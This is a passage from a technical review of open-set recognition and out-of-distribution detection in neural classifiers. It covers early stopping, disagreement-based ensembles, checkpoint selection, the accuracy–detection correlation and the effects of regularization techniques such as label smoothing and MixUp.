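Zhu and colleagues also applied their method to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The energy score's average FPR95 fell from 57.5% to 47.3% with fine-tuning and to 55.0% with the pruning variant. Because they started from a fully trained network, these results show that forgetting can help at that scale, but not that detection had peaked during training. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the epoch-by-epoch curve on ImageNet or a similarly large dataset.

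The closest result is in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard network, then declined slightly among the more accurate ones. The curve looks like the one in *Unleashing Mask*, but each point is a separate finished network. Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to techniques such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and narrows the range of the largest logits. This explanation does not involve learning atypical images late in training.

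Some evidence suggests that long training helps. Late in training, the features of each class often bunch tightly around the class average, an effect known as neural collapse. *NECO* (2023) reports that, as this happens, the average feature vector of unknown images moves towards a right angle with the class averages. This could help scores that use directions in feature space, although some unknown images may still lie close to a known class even if their average does not. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), layers with stronger collapse had lower detection error in a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. This result compares layers of a trained network, so it also doesn't settle whether training for more epochs improves detection.

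Researchers had already seen detection in text classifiers decline with longer training. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) tested pretrained language models at points between 1,000 and 20,000 steps of fine-tuning on a classification task. Detection got worse in almost every case, and FPR worsened more than AUROC. In one test in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), AUROC fell from 0.955 after one epoch to 0.919 after ten.

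The cause may be different because these models already have broad knowledge of language when classification training begins. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) tracked the language model RoBERTa as it learned to classify short film reviews as positive or negative. As its accuracy rose, its features gradually lost information about sentence length and word order, and it became worse at flagging reviews from another collection. An open-set system should accept those reviews because they are also positive or negative, but the loss of general features could also make unknown classes harder to detect.

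Not all larger language models follow this pattern. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) found that further training LLaMA models on the known data usually made unfamiliar text easier to detect. Training the models to generate the label as text worked better than attaching a classifier.

### Partly trained generative models

Montazeran and Köthe (2025) found in *OOD Detection with Immature Models* that a partly trained Glow model often detects unfamiliar images as well as a fully trained one, or better. Glow is a generative model that learns from unlabelled images, without classes, and estimates how probable any given image is.

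Their score measures how strongly an image would change the model if training continued on it. For each layer $j$ with weights $\phi_j$, they computed

$$s_j(x) = \log \lVert \nabla_{\phi_j} \log p(x) \rVert^2$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's probability density for the image. They recorded the usual range of this value in each layer on images from the familiar dataset. An image counts as unusual if its values, taken over all layers, fall far from those ranges.

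A model trained on house numbers distinguished them from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.977 after 10 epochs and 0.924 after the full 250. Across 20 pairings of colour datasets, with images tested one at a time, the partly trained model did better than the fully trained one in 16, tied in one and did worse in three. In nine of the 16, the difference was less than 0.01. The epoch used for the partly trained model varied between datasets, from 10 to 150, and if Montazeran and Köthe chose it by AUROC, the comparison favours the partly trained model.

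Some of the losses were larger. A model trained on small ImageNet pictures had an AUROC of 0.895 against house numbers after 40 epochs, compared with 0.999 after full training. A model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.589 against those ImageNet pictures at epoch 100, compared with 0.700 at the end of training.

Montazeran and Köthe suggest that their detector relies mainly on colours, textures and simple structures, which the model, Glow, learns early. Further training makes the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more when the training images are simple, such as house numbers. With complex training images, the gap between the scores usually widens, but it is often already large enough to tell the images apart. Glow is trained without labels, so training on cat images doesn't raise a cat logit, and the explanation for classifiers can't apply to it unchanged.

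Other generative models can benefit from longer training. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) used a diffusion model, which learns to recover data from noise, to judge when another model's scientific predictions would be wrong. The diffusion model's likelihood estimates became more informative up to 500 epochs, the last stage tested.

Theory does predict a temporary advantage for one kind of generative model. In *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, Kim and Kim (2026) analyse a simple autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, trained on tight clusters of normal items plus a few unlabelled outliers. They prove that, under certain conditions, the network goes through a period early in training when it reproduces every normal item more accurately than any outlier far enough from the clusters. This period lasts longer if outliers are rarer and the clusters are tighter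 and more equal in size.

This resembles the order in which classifiers learn typical and atypical examples. But the autoencoder's training set includes the outliers, and the advantage can end because the network learns to reproduce them too. A classifier never trains on its unknown classes, so their scores can rise only through what it learns from images of the known classes.

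## Early stopping as a method for finding novel classes

Stopping ordinary training early can at best recover the stage at which a classifier rejected unknown inputs most reliably, and the rejection still depends on a score from that one network. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) uses early stopping differently. Its method trains several networks on images of an unknown class that have deliberately been given wrong labels, and whether the networks can detect that class depends on when training stops. The method builds on earlier research into mislabelled data.

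### Stopping before a network learns wrong labels

According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), early stopping seldom improves accuracy much when the labels are correct and the classes are clearly separable, such as cats and dogs. It matters far more when some labels are wrong.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, replaced varying shares of MNIST's labels with random ones. After 200 epochs, a four-layer network reproduced nearly all the wrong labels. When they stopped training early, the network gave almost every training image its correct digit, even with half the labels corrupted.

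How long a network can train before it learns wrong labels depends on the kind of error. In *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2019) gave 40% of CIFAR-100 images wrong labels. The network learned these labels sooner when all the mislabeled images in a class got the same wrong label than when their labels were scattered across classes. In both cases, it learned most of the wrong labels late in training.

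### Training networks to disagree

Țifrea and colleagues imagine a hospital that diagnoses X-rays as they arrive and searches each week's images for signs of a new disease. The hospital has labelled X-rays of known diseases and an unlabelled batch that may contain the new one. The method has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images.
2. Choose one known label and give it to every image in the batch.
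3. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier on the labelled images and the batch together. Keep the version with the highest accuracy on a separate validation set of known classes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a fresh copy and a different label.
5. Flag the images on which the copies disagree most.

A group of networks whose outputs are combined is called an ensemble, and this method is called ensembles with regularized disagreement (ERD). If $f_{i,c}(x)$ is the softmax value that network $i$ gives class $c$, two networks disagree by

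$$\rho_{ij}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |f_{i,c}(x) - f_{j,c}(x)|$$

This is 0 for identical outputs and 1 when the networks put all their probability on different classes. With $M$ networks, the score is the average over all pairs:

$$D(x) = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}(x)$$

Unlike the detection scores in earlier sections, $D$ is high for unknown inputs.

This example uses a cat-or-dog classifier and a batch of cats, dogs and foxes. Network A trains with the whole batch labelled "cat", and network B trains with the whole batch labelled "dog". The softmax values below are invented and give cat first, then dog.

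| Image and stage | Network A | Network B | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, training stopped in time | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.80 |
| Cat, training stopped in time | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.85, 0.15) | 0.10 |
| Cat, training continued too long | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.78 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags the fox and accepts the cat if training stops in time. If training runs too long, network B learns to label the cats in the batch as dogs, and the threshold flags them too. Stopping immediately wouldn't work either, because both networks start as copies of the same classifier and agree on every input.

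The networks learn the label "dog" for the foxes first because no labelled image contradicts it. When a cat is labelled "dog", every correctly labelled cat pushes the prediction back towards "cat". One test used five CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other five as novel. Each known class had about 4,000 correctly labelled images and about 500 more in the batch. For most known classes, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones by about eight to one, while every novel image carried the artificial label.

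Still, in ERD every cat in network B's batch has the same wrong label, and Song and colleagues found that networks learn wrong labels of this kind sooner. That probably shortens the useful period.

How the outputs are combined also matters. Ordinary ensembles usually average the networks' softmax values and measure how evenly the average spreads over the classes. The fox's outputs average to (0.5, 0.5), but so do the outputs for a blurry cat if both networks give it (0.5, 0.5). The disagreement score separates the two images, since it is 0.8 for the fox and 0 for the cat. Over six tests, ERD's mean AUROC was 0.94 with the disagreement score and 0.77 with the score based on averaging. For ordinary ensembles, whose members differ only through random variation in training, the disagreement score did slightly worse than averaging.

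### The proof and its assumptions

Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a simplified network and dataset. Their proof applies a theorem by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak to the labelled images and the artificially labelled batch taken together. Suppose these images form $Q$ clusters whose centres, vectors of length 1, are the rows of a matrix $C$. How well the network can tell the centres apart depends on $\lambda$, the smallest eigenvalue of

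$$\Sigma = (CC^\top) \odot \mathbb{E}_g\big[\sigma'(Cg)\,\sigma'(Cg)^\top\big]$$

where $g$ is a random Gaussian vector and $\sigma'$ is the derivative of the network's activation function. If two centres coincide, $\lambda$ is zero. The main assumptions are:

- The clusters are of similar size. Every image lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of its cluster's centre, and clusters with different labels have centres at least $2\epsilon$ apart.
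- The clusters are tight, with $\epsilon$ at most a constant times $\delta\lambda^2/Q^2$. Here $\delta$ is the gap between the numbers that stand for the labels, which is at most $2/(K-1)$ for $K$ known classes.
- At most a share $\rho \leq \delta/8$ of each cluster has a wrong label.
- Novel images never share a cluster with known images whose correct label differs from the artificial one.
- The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function and at least on the order of $Q^2\lVert C\rVert^4/\lambda^4$ units, where $\lVert C\rVert$ is the largest singular value of $C$. Gradient descent on the squared error trains only this layer, starting from random weights.

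Under these conditions, after a number of steps proportional to $\lVert C\rVert^2/\lambda$, the network with high probability gives every known image its correct label and every novel image the artificial label. The same holds for new images close to the cluster centres, so the ensemble can also detect novel images outside the batch.

The experiments fall outside these conditions. With five known classes, $\delta$ is at most 0.5, so the theorem applies only if at most 6.25% of a cluster's labels are wrong. In the CIFAR-10 test, about 11% were wrong for most known classes. With 50 known classes, the limit drops to about 0.5%. ERD also normally starts from a trained classifier, not from random weights, and its networks use ReLUs, which aren't smooth. The proof explains why a good stopping time can exist, but it doesn't guarantee one for these networks.

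Early stopping helps least with near unknowns. If a cluster of foxes has almost the same centre as a cluster of dogs, $\lambda$ is close to zero, and the theorem then requires tighter clusters, a wider network and more training steps.

### Results

Țifrea and colleagues tested ensembles of three small networks, each fine-tuned for up to ten epochs. Both the batches and the further images used to measure detection were half from known classes and half from novel ones. Ordinary ensembles had five networks but didn't use the batch, so a fairer comparison is with a single early-stopped classifier trained to separate the labelled training images from the batch.

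| Known and novel classes | Ordinary ensemble | Training set against batch | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, five classes each | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes each | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The numbers are AUROCs. On the split CIFAR-10 data, a threshold that caught 95% of the novel images also flagged 43% of the known ones, compared with 61% for the ordinary ensemble. That is a clear improvement, but the hospital's experts would still have many false alarms to check.

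ERD was not very sensitive to its settings. With two networks instead of three, AUROC on split CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.89, and five networks raised it to 0.93. Different choices of artificial labels changed AUROC by about 0.01. With a batch of 1,000 images, five networks reached 0.87. Training from random weights instead of a finished classifier raised the three-network result from 0.89 to 0.94 but required much more computation.

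ERD did less well in a later comparison. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, ran it with a different network and found an AUROC of 0.793 on split CIFAR-10 and 0.713 on split CIFAR-100. On split CIFAR-100, thresholding the largest logit of a single ordinary network did better, at 0.760.

They were testing ERD against their own method, which fine-tunes one network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for every image in the batch. The labelled examples counteract this training on known images but not on novel ones. The method uses the same imbalance as ERD with a third of the computation. It reached about 0.81 on split CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on the harder split CIFAR-100, where it also scored below the largest logit.

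### Where the method fails

The batch has to contain the novel class. If it contains foxes but no wolves, nothing in particular would make the networks disagree about a wolf that arrives later, unless it resembles the foxes. Țifrea and colleagues tested unfamiliar versions of the novel images by adding corruptions such as noise. Average AUROC on split CIFAR-10 stayed above 0.9, but the corrupted images still belonged to the novel classes in the batch.

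ERD also needs more than an isolated example of a new class, so it suits an outbreak better than a single rare case. It cannot check whether an image is novel as soon as the image arrives, because it first has to collect a batch and fine-tune on it. The fine-tuning took only about six minutes with the networks running in parallel.

The period in which stopping works is shorter for near unknowns, which are novel images that resemble known ones. The labelled examples also pull the predictions for these images towards known labels, so the networks take longer to fit the artificial label. On split CIFAR-10, validation accuracy began to fall at about epoch 8, before the networks had fitted all the novel images. If training stops then, the networks do not yet disagree about some of the novel images, but training longer makes them disagree about known ones.

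ERD can fail at detecting unseen diseases, the task that motivated it. Across a benchmark of X-rays, eye photographs and tissue images, it raised the average AUROC to 0.91, from 0.85 for the best earlier method, but that average includes tests on corrupted images and images from unrelated fields. On unseen diseases within one collection of chest X-rays, a five-network ERD ensemble scored 0.46, no better than guessing. On another collection it scored 0.77.

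Another problem for open-set recognition is that the batch may differ from the training set in more than its classes. When the batch contained mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, five networks separated them from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.96, but an open-set system should accept the corrupted photographs. ERD could likewise flag ordinary cases after a hospital buys a new X-ray machine.

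### Choosing when to stop

ERD can use validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, without labelled examples of the novel class. When a network starts learning the label "dog" for the batch's cats, it also starts mislabelling cats in the validation set, so falling accuracy reveals the error the method must avoid. In ordinary training, validation performance is less closely linked to novel-class detection. Zhu and colleagues found that detection worsened while the test loss was still falling, so a developer watching that loss would have trained past the best stage for detection.

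Even for closed-set accuracy, no single signal works best everywhere. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared several on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. When they completed the run and then chose among all the saved checkpoints, selecting by accuracy or a similar measure often worked at least as well as selecting by validation loss. The same measure could do worse when they also used it to end training after a fixed number of epochs without improvement. This may be because accuracy can stall for a while and then rise again. Saving checkpoints and choosing later avoids the risk of stopping during a stall, but it takes more computing time.

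Training can also stop when the training error or loss reaches a target. If Song and colleagues know the share of wrong labels, they stop when the training error equals it. With 40% wrong labels, they stop when the network's answers differ from 40% of the given labels. This rule assumes that the network learns every correct label before any wrong one, and it performed worse than choosing the point with the lowest error on a correctly labelled validation set. *Unleashing Mask* uses a loss target, but has no comparable known rate on which to base it.

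Other stopping signals use only the training set. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) introduces Label Wave, which tracks changes in the network's predictions during training. Hölzl and colleagues measure the angle between the network's last-layer weights and the change that each training example would make to them. Their measure is high when most examples would move the weights in the direction they already point, and it falls when a few unusual examples stand out. On ImageNet it added about 2.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 16 seconds for checking a small validation set. Since Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline in detection to atypical examples, a measure that responds to such examples might help find the point where the decline begins, but Hölzl and colleagues tested theirs only on the accuracy of known-class labels.

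### A confidence metric for use with negative examples

Developers who have images from outside the known classes can measure rejection during training. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, propose a metric that combines known validation images with such negative examples. For $N_K$ known images with correct classes $y_n$ and $N_N$ negative ones, it is

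$$\gamma^+ = \frac{1}{N_K}\sum_{n=1}^{N_K} S_{y_n}(x_n), \qquad \gamma^- = \frac{1}{N_N}\sum_{n=1}^{N_N}\Big(1 - \max_c S_c(x_n) + \frac{1}{K}\Big), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\gamma^+ + \gamma^-}{2}$$

The term $1/K$ is included because the largest of $K$ softmax values can't be lower than $1/K$. Palechor and colleagues leave the term out for networks with an extra "none" class. The best possible value of $\gamma$ is 1.

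Suppose a cat-or-dog network gives an image of a cat a softmax value of 0.9 for "cat", and its largest softmax value for a negative image is 0.6. Then $\gamma^+$ is 0.9, $\gamma^-$ is $1 - 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9$, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If further training raises the two softmax values to 0.99 and 0.95, $\gamma$ drops to 0.77. The cat image still scores higher than the negative image, so the metric penalises rising confidence even when a suitable threshold would still separate the two.

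Palechor and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks for 120 epochs on three selections of ImageNet classes and compared the last epoch with the one with the highest $\gamma$. The results below are for networks trained only on known classes. The third and fourth columns give the share of known images that the network accepted and labelled correctly when the threshold let through 1% or 10% of the unknown images.

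| Known and unknown classes | Epoch | At 1% | At 10% | Closed-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds; objects, food and vehicles | 20 | 54.3% | 66.4% | 66.7% |
| | 120 | 32.6% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Hunting dogs; toy dogs, foxes and other four-legged animals | 39 | 13.4% | 38.4% | 65.9% |
| | 120 | 18.9% | 44.3% | 68.3% |
| Mixed classes; related mixed classes | 15 | 23.9% | 50.9% | 74.5% |
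| | 120 | None | 54.0% | 77.7% |

"None" means that no threshold could limit acceptance of unknowns to 1%, because the network gave too many of them a softmax value of practically 1.

Stopping at epoch 20 greatly improved rejection of far unknowns and lowered accuracy by about one point. This is further evidence that networks detect novel classes better midway through training, and it comes from larger, more detailed images than CIFAR-10's. The earlier network was mostly worse with nearer unknowns, similar to the finding in *Unleashing Mask* that forgetting atypical images didn't help with near unknowns. The comparison covers only two epochs per network, so detection may have peaked at a different epoch.

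Palechor and colleagues recommend the metric only for networks trained with negative examples, because it stops ordinary training too early for good closed-set accuracy. For networks trained to spread their probability evenly on negatives, it selected epochs 101 to 114. With 1% of unknown images accepted, the share of correctly accepted known images rose from 40.9% to 53.5% in the easiest test and fell by one and three points in the other two. These networks have already trained on the negative classes, so a high $\gamma^-$ may show only that they recognise those classes.

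### Recent work on choosing checkpoints

Two methods use the geometry of a network's features to choose the checkpoint likely to be most accurate on altered images of known classes. Both need only data like the training set. *TopoGeoScore* (2026) tests its score on 21 checkpoints of a CIFAR-10 network, saved every ten epochs. In a CIFAR experiment in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026), the last checkpoint, epoch 199, was the most accurate on altered images, at 89.8%, compared with 71.3% at epoch 60. A developer who stopped training early to improve rejection of novel classes could therefore lose accuracy on blurred or noisy images of known classes.

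In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) address the lack of unknown examples, which they describe as an often neglected problem. Their method sets a detector's parameters using only the network's training data. It does not determine which training epoch to use.

A developer who has no negative examples could hold some known classes out of a trial run, find the epoch at which the network rejects them best, and stop the full run there. The result would depend on which classes the developer held out. In the ImageNet tests, stopping early helped a network trained on dog breeds reject vehicles, but it made a network trained on hunting dogs worse at rejecting foxes and other animals.

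## Whether more accurate classifiers reject unseen classes better

Vaze and colleagues found a strong link between an image classifier's accuracy on known classes and its ability to reject unseen ones. If higher accuracy always brought better rejection, developers would get better open-set recognition from the accuracy gains that image-recognition research already produces. Later experiments, also on images, suggest that the link depends on how a network became more accurate and on which detection score the developer uses.

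### A correlation of 0.95

Vaze and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network in three ways. One was ordinary cross-entropy training, with the largest softmax value as the detection score. The other two were versions of ARPL, a specialised method that scores an image by its distance from learned points that stand for "not this class". The researchers ran five standard tests, each with some classes known and others held out. The easiest used handwritten digits, and the hardest used TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes. Closed-set accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95.

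Part of that correlation probably comes from the datasets. Digits are easier than TinyImageNet images both to classify and to tell from unseen classes. Accuracy and rejection would therefore correlate across the five tests even if improving the classifier on any one of them did not improve rejection.

One comparison on ImageNet tested every network on the same known and unknown classes. Across several families of architecture, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and the ability to reject unknown ones was 0.63 for the Easy set of unknown classes and 0.88 for the Hard set. Within the ResNet family, whose members differ mainly in depth, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.99. A vision transformer didn't fit the trend, but its pretraining had included classes from the unknown sets.

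Vaze and colleagues then improved the training on TinyImageNet step by step and used the largest logit as the detection score. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to training | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, random cropping | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| Stronger random alterations to the images | 79.8% | 0.766 |
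| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Gradual increase of the learning rate at the start | 82.5% | 0.784 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 0.840 |

Accuracy and AUROC rose together, but not in proportion. Training for 200 epochs instead of 100, with a better schedule, raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 0.052. Label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but AUROC by 0.046.

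The experiment also cast doubt on earlier progress in the field. Papers had usually compared new methods on this test with a published baseline of 0.577, from networks trained for just 30 epochs. The leading version of ARPL had a published score of 0.782, which rose to 0.825 with the improved training, slightly below the 0.830 of an ordinary classifier.

### From known errors to unknown classes

To explain the correlation, Vaze and colleagues turn to calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label and $y$ the true one, this means

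$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every value of $p$. Their argument runs as follows:

1. With unlimited training data, the classifier that minimises cross-entropy is perfectly calibrated.
2. A classifier that makes fewer errors on test images is probably closer to that minimum, and so better calibrated.
3. A well-calibrated classifier has low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.
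4. If low confidence indicates an unknown class, better classifiers should be better at rejecting unknown classes.

The argument does not link errors on known classes to inputs from unknown ones, because calibration in this sense covers only inputs from known classes. A cat-or-dog classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still give every fox a confidence of 0.99. To be calibrated on foxes, it would need a confidence of zero, because both labels are always wrong. This is impossible, since the larger of two softmax values is at least 0.5.

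Calibration also doesn't require a classifier to tell its classes apart. If cats and dogs are equally common, a classifier that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for detecting foxes is 0.5.

Krumpl and colleagues checked the link between calibration and detection on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The rank correlation between calibration error and AUROC was −0.17, so better calibration went with only slightly better detection. Almost all of this correlation came from networks trained on images altered to mislead them. Among the others, calibration had little or no correlation with detection.

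Vaze and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the growth of feature vectors during training. Hard images keep shorter vectors than easy ones. A stronger classifier should widen this difference, and it may treat unknown images like hard ones. This explanation also assumes that the network is uncertain about novel images, which is least likely for unknown classes that resemble known ones.

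### One architecture, 56 training recipes

Krumpl and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture, so neither size nor design could explain differences between them. The networks differed in how they were trained, for example in how the training images were altered or whether training began without labels. The researchers tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight sets of unknown images, ranging from near unknowns to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

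More accurate classifiers tended to detect unseen classes better, but only up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (76.19%). The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 up to that level, −0.08 above it, and 0.04 over the whole range. In a smaller check, four vision transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting unseen classes.

The evidence for the rising part comes mainly from adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it. One network trained without alterations had an accuracy of 75.9% and an average AUROC of 0.889, but training it the same way with large alterations reduced these to 56.2% and 0.744. Adversarial training also narrows the gaps between logits, so the drop in AUROC may come from that instead of from the lower accuracy.

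A correlation of −0.08 is close to none, but it hides large differences between recipes.

| Training recipe | Closed-set accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix, which combines altered versions of one image | 77.63% | 0.897 |
| AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen alterations | 77.52% | 0.895 |
| MixUp, which blends two images | 77.55% | 0.841 |
| CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another | 78.62% | 0.797 |
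| timm D, a recipe combining several techniques | 79.95% | 0.835 |
| TorchVision 2, which combines MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing with other techniques | 80.92% | 0.743 |

The networks trained with AugMix and MixUp were almost equally accurate, but their AUROCs differed by 0.056. The AutoAugment and timm D networks had nearly the same calibration error, at 2.7% and 3.0%, but timm D was clearly worse at detecting unseen classes despite being more accurate.

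### How mixed labels limit the logits

With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit pulls further ahead of the others. Label smoothing removes this incentive. It moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of the label away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ known classes:

$$y'_c = 1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{K} \ \text{ for the correct class}, \qquad y'_k = \frac{\varepsilon}{K} \ \text{ for each other class}$$

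Cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax values equal these targets. The best lead for the correct logit is therefore

$$\log \frac{1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K}{\varepsilon/K}$$

With label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds the others by about 4.5, and it rises if the gap grows beyond that.

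MixUp and CutMix mix the labels along with the images. If MixUp blends 60% of a cat picture with 40% of a dog picture, the label becomes 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and the loss is lowest when the cat logit is only 0.41 higher than the dog logit. Some training images are still nearly pure cat, but training on mixed labels pushes the logits less strongly toward very large values.

Label smoothing can weaken detection of unseen classes because known images normally have larger logits than unknown ones, and smoothing can shrink that difference. Suppose the leading logit is ahead by 10 on a typical dog, which is a known class, and by 4 on a fox, which is unseen. If label smoothing reduces the dog's lead to 4.5 and leaves the fox's unchanged, the two become hard to separate. Detection suffers less if the fox's lead also shrinks.

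Krumpl and colleagues found this kind of compression when they compared the standard network with three others. MixUp made the feature vectors shorter, less varied and concentrated along fewer directions. CutMix had a slightly stronger effect, and TorchVision 2 had a much stronger one, increasing the share of activations close to zero more than a hundredfold. The table gives FPR95 for nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection.

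| Training recipe | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct cuts off unusually large activations before it computes a score. It works well on the standard network because unknown images there produce more uneven activations than known ones, but the other recipes weaken this difference. Performance dropped less for scores based on distances between features or on statistics of the activations. For example, GRAM compares activation statistics across many layers with those of the training images, and its average AUROC over the 56 networks was only 1.7 points lower than on the standard one.

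In a statistical breakdown of all the results, the pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. The type of unknown image accounted for 34%. A detector's score on the standard ResNet-50 is therefore a poor predictor of its score on a network trained differently.

### Novel images and misclassified known ones

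Earlier research had suggested that the correlation might have another cause, which is that detectors mainly separate correctly classified images from everything else and so confuse misclassified known images with novel ones. Krumpl and colleagues tested this by calculating AUROC separately for known images that the network got right and those it got wrong. The last column of the table shows how well each score separates correctly classified known images from misclassified ones.

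| Detection score | Correct known against unknown | Misclassified known against unknown | Correct against misclassified known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Distance to nearby training images (KNN) | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

A score that responded only to likely errors would be near 0.5 in the middle column. The largest softmax value scores higher, so it detects some novelty, but it also responds strongly to errors. GRAM detects novel images equally well whether or not the network labels the known images correctly. On the standard ResNet-50, all 21 detectors separated misclassified known images from unknown ones better than chance.

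These figures also show how accuracy can raise AUROC without any improvement in recognising novelty. If the network classifies a share $a$ of known images correctly, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the AUROCs in the first two columns. For the largest softmax value, an accuracy of 76% gives 0.852. Raising accuracy to 81% gives 0.863, even if both component scores stay the same. For GRAM, the same change makes no difference.

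The effect would be larger in the TinyImageNet experiment, where accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2% before Vaze and colleagues combined networks. If the gap between the two component scores was also 0.23 there, the change in accuracy alone would have added about 0.046 to AUROC, roughly a third of the actual gain of 0.134. This estimate is rough because the gap comes from a different dataset and a different detection score.

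Confusing errors with novelty can be useful. If a skin classifier labels a mole as melanoma, an open-set test counts rejecting the image as a mistake, because moles are a known class. In a clinic, the rejection could send the image to a dermatologist and prevent a wrong diagnosis. GRAM would be as likely to accept the mislabelled mole as a correctly labelled one.

Training can make this trade-off worse. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *Open-world Machine Learning* that outlier exposure and other popular detection methods often make misclassified known images harder to detect. A developer who wants to catch both misclassified known images and images from unseen classes therefore has to test for both.

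### Regularization and the space between classes

Label smoothing, MixUp and CutMix are forms of regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested all three, along with weight decay, in *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition*. They scored each image by the distance from its features to the nearest class average, without using the logits. The table shows accuracy followed by AUROC, averaged over three runs.

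| Regularization | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 unknown | TinyImageNet, 100 classes each | Aircraft, 35 families each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0%, 0.65 | 62.7%, 0.53 | 79.4%, 0.65 |
| Weight decay | 94.8%, 0.88 | 65.5%, 0.69 | 80.7%, 0.66 |
| Label smoothing | 93.2%, 0.80 | 62.1%, 0.68 | 79.1%, 0.57 |
| MixUp | 95.3%, 0.83 | 66.8%, 0.63 | 80.8%, 0.68 |
| CutMix | 95.3%, 0.89 | 67.5%, 0.69 | 76.4%, 0.61 |

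On TinyImageNet, label smoothing slightly lowered accuracy but raised AUROC from near chance to 0.68, so detection can improve greatly without any gain in accuracy. The gains were large partly because the baseline was weak. The unregularized networks had no weight decay, which most image classifiers already use. Stronger weight decay doesn't necessarily help, since it worsened detection on DenseNet-101 in the *Unleashing Mask* experiments.

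Rabin and colleagues attribute the gains to the positions of the classes in feature space. With label smoothing on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between class averages fell from 0.58 to 0.21, so the classes moved apart. The similarity between images and their own class average rose from 0.84 to 0.92, so each class became more compact. Unknown images also moved away from the known classes, as their average similarity to the class averages fell from 0.56 to 0.27.

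On the aircraft images, label smoothing hardly moved the classes apart, and detection got worse. Many aircraft families look alike, and CutMix may also cover the details that distinguish them, such as an engine.

Smaller weights don't explain the improved detection of unseen classes. On CIFAR-10, weight decay and CutMix both greatly improved detection, but weight decay reduced the sum of the squared weights from about 35,500 to 1,400, while CutMix raised it to 39,600.

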